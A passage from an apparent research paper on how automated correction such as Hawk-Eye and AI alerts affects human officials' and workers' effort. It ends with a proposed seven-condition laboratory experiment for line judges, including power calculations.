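| Upwork, switches visible | A hiring specialist | Yes | About −0.36 |
| Professional tennis | Players, officials and spectators | No | Unknown, probably more severe |

Under the model, people should make less effort in the first three settings. In the clinics, effort apparently fell little, if at all. One possible explanation is that clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the alerts that experts reviewed. They may also have been learning from the tool. On Upwork, both groups had the AI's help, so the experiment shows how visibility changed their use of that help, but not whether having it made their first answers worse.

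For officials to reach the turning point, a public reversal would have to hurt nearly three times as much as a visible correction on Upwork. That seems possible in front of a full stadium. But the Upwork figure mostly reflects the lost chance of further work, and tennis did not at first use Hawk-Eye to grade its officials, so the two penalties may have little in common beyond being measured on the same scale.

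The caption experiment does not belong in the table, since nobody corrected the captions. Nor does the fact-checking one, where the machine spoke first.

### Separating correction, publicity and remedy

A laboratory version of line judging could test the model more directly. Participants acting as officials would watch short films of tennis balls bouncing near a line and call each ball in or out. Two other people would act as players and lose money whenever a wrong call against them stood. The officials' pay should be fixed. Pay based on final accuracy would give them a financial reason to relax when their calls could be corrected, and pay based on initial accuracy would give them a reason to concentrate regardless of how they felt about being corrected.

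The researchers would randomly assign each official to one of seven conditions. In all but the first, a system would detect the same share of mistakes, say 40%, chosen at random from each kind.

| Condition | What happens to a detected mistake | Who sees it | After a reversed out call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No checking | Nobody | – |
| 2 | The system records it | The official | – |
| 3 | The system records it | The official, the players and an audience | – |
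| 4 | The system reverses it | The official | The point goes to a player automatically |
| 5 | The system reverses it | The official, the players and an audience | The point goes to a player automatically |
| 6 | The system reverses it | The official | The official must decide who gets the point |
| 7 | The system reverses it | The official, the players and an audience | The official must decide who gets the point |

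In conditions 4 and 6, the players would learn the final result but not that the official had first ruled wrongly. In condition 6, the official would make the extra ruling alone, and in condition 7 the players could argue about it.

Comparing conditions 3 and 5 would isolate the safety-net effect. Officials are equally exposed in both, but in condition 5 the right call prevails, which lowers the stake by ηw. Comparing 2 with 4 should give the same change in stake without an audience. Comparing 4 with 5 would measure the effect of publicity, and comparing 1 with 5 would show which side of the turning point officials are on when a reversal is public but easy to put right.

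The extra ruling in conditions 6 and 7 follows only mistaken out calls, so it should make officials more reluctant to call balls out. If this shift were much larger in condition 7 than in condition 6, officials would be avoiding the argument with the players more than the difficulty of the decision. That explanation best fits the closest serves in tennis, but the match data could not test it.

The films should include balls landing at known distances on both sides of the line, so that researchers can estimate the official's threshold and sensitivity separately. They could measure effort by letting officials slow down a film, which would make the session longer. Some officials should see every bounce only once, as line judges do, because extra effort may help less without a second look.

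Such an experiment would need about 700 officials, with 100 in each condition. Suppose each official makes 200 calls and gets about 80% right, and that true ability varies between officials with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy between any two conditions. Finding an audience whose opinion the officials care about may be harder than finding the officials. Trainee line judges, watched by the people they will later work with, would be a better choice than strangers online.

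An eighth condition could repeat the fifth, but with a person instead of a machine checking the calls, using slow-motion film. If the two checkers caught the same share of mistakes, any difference in the officials' calls would come from how the officials felt about the source of the correction.
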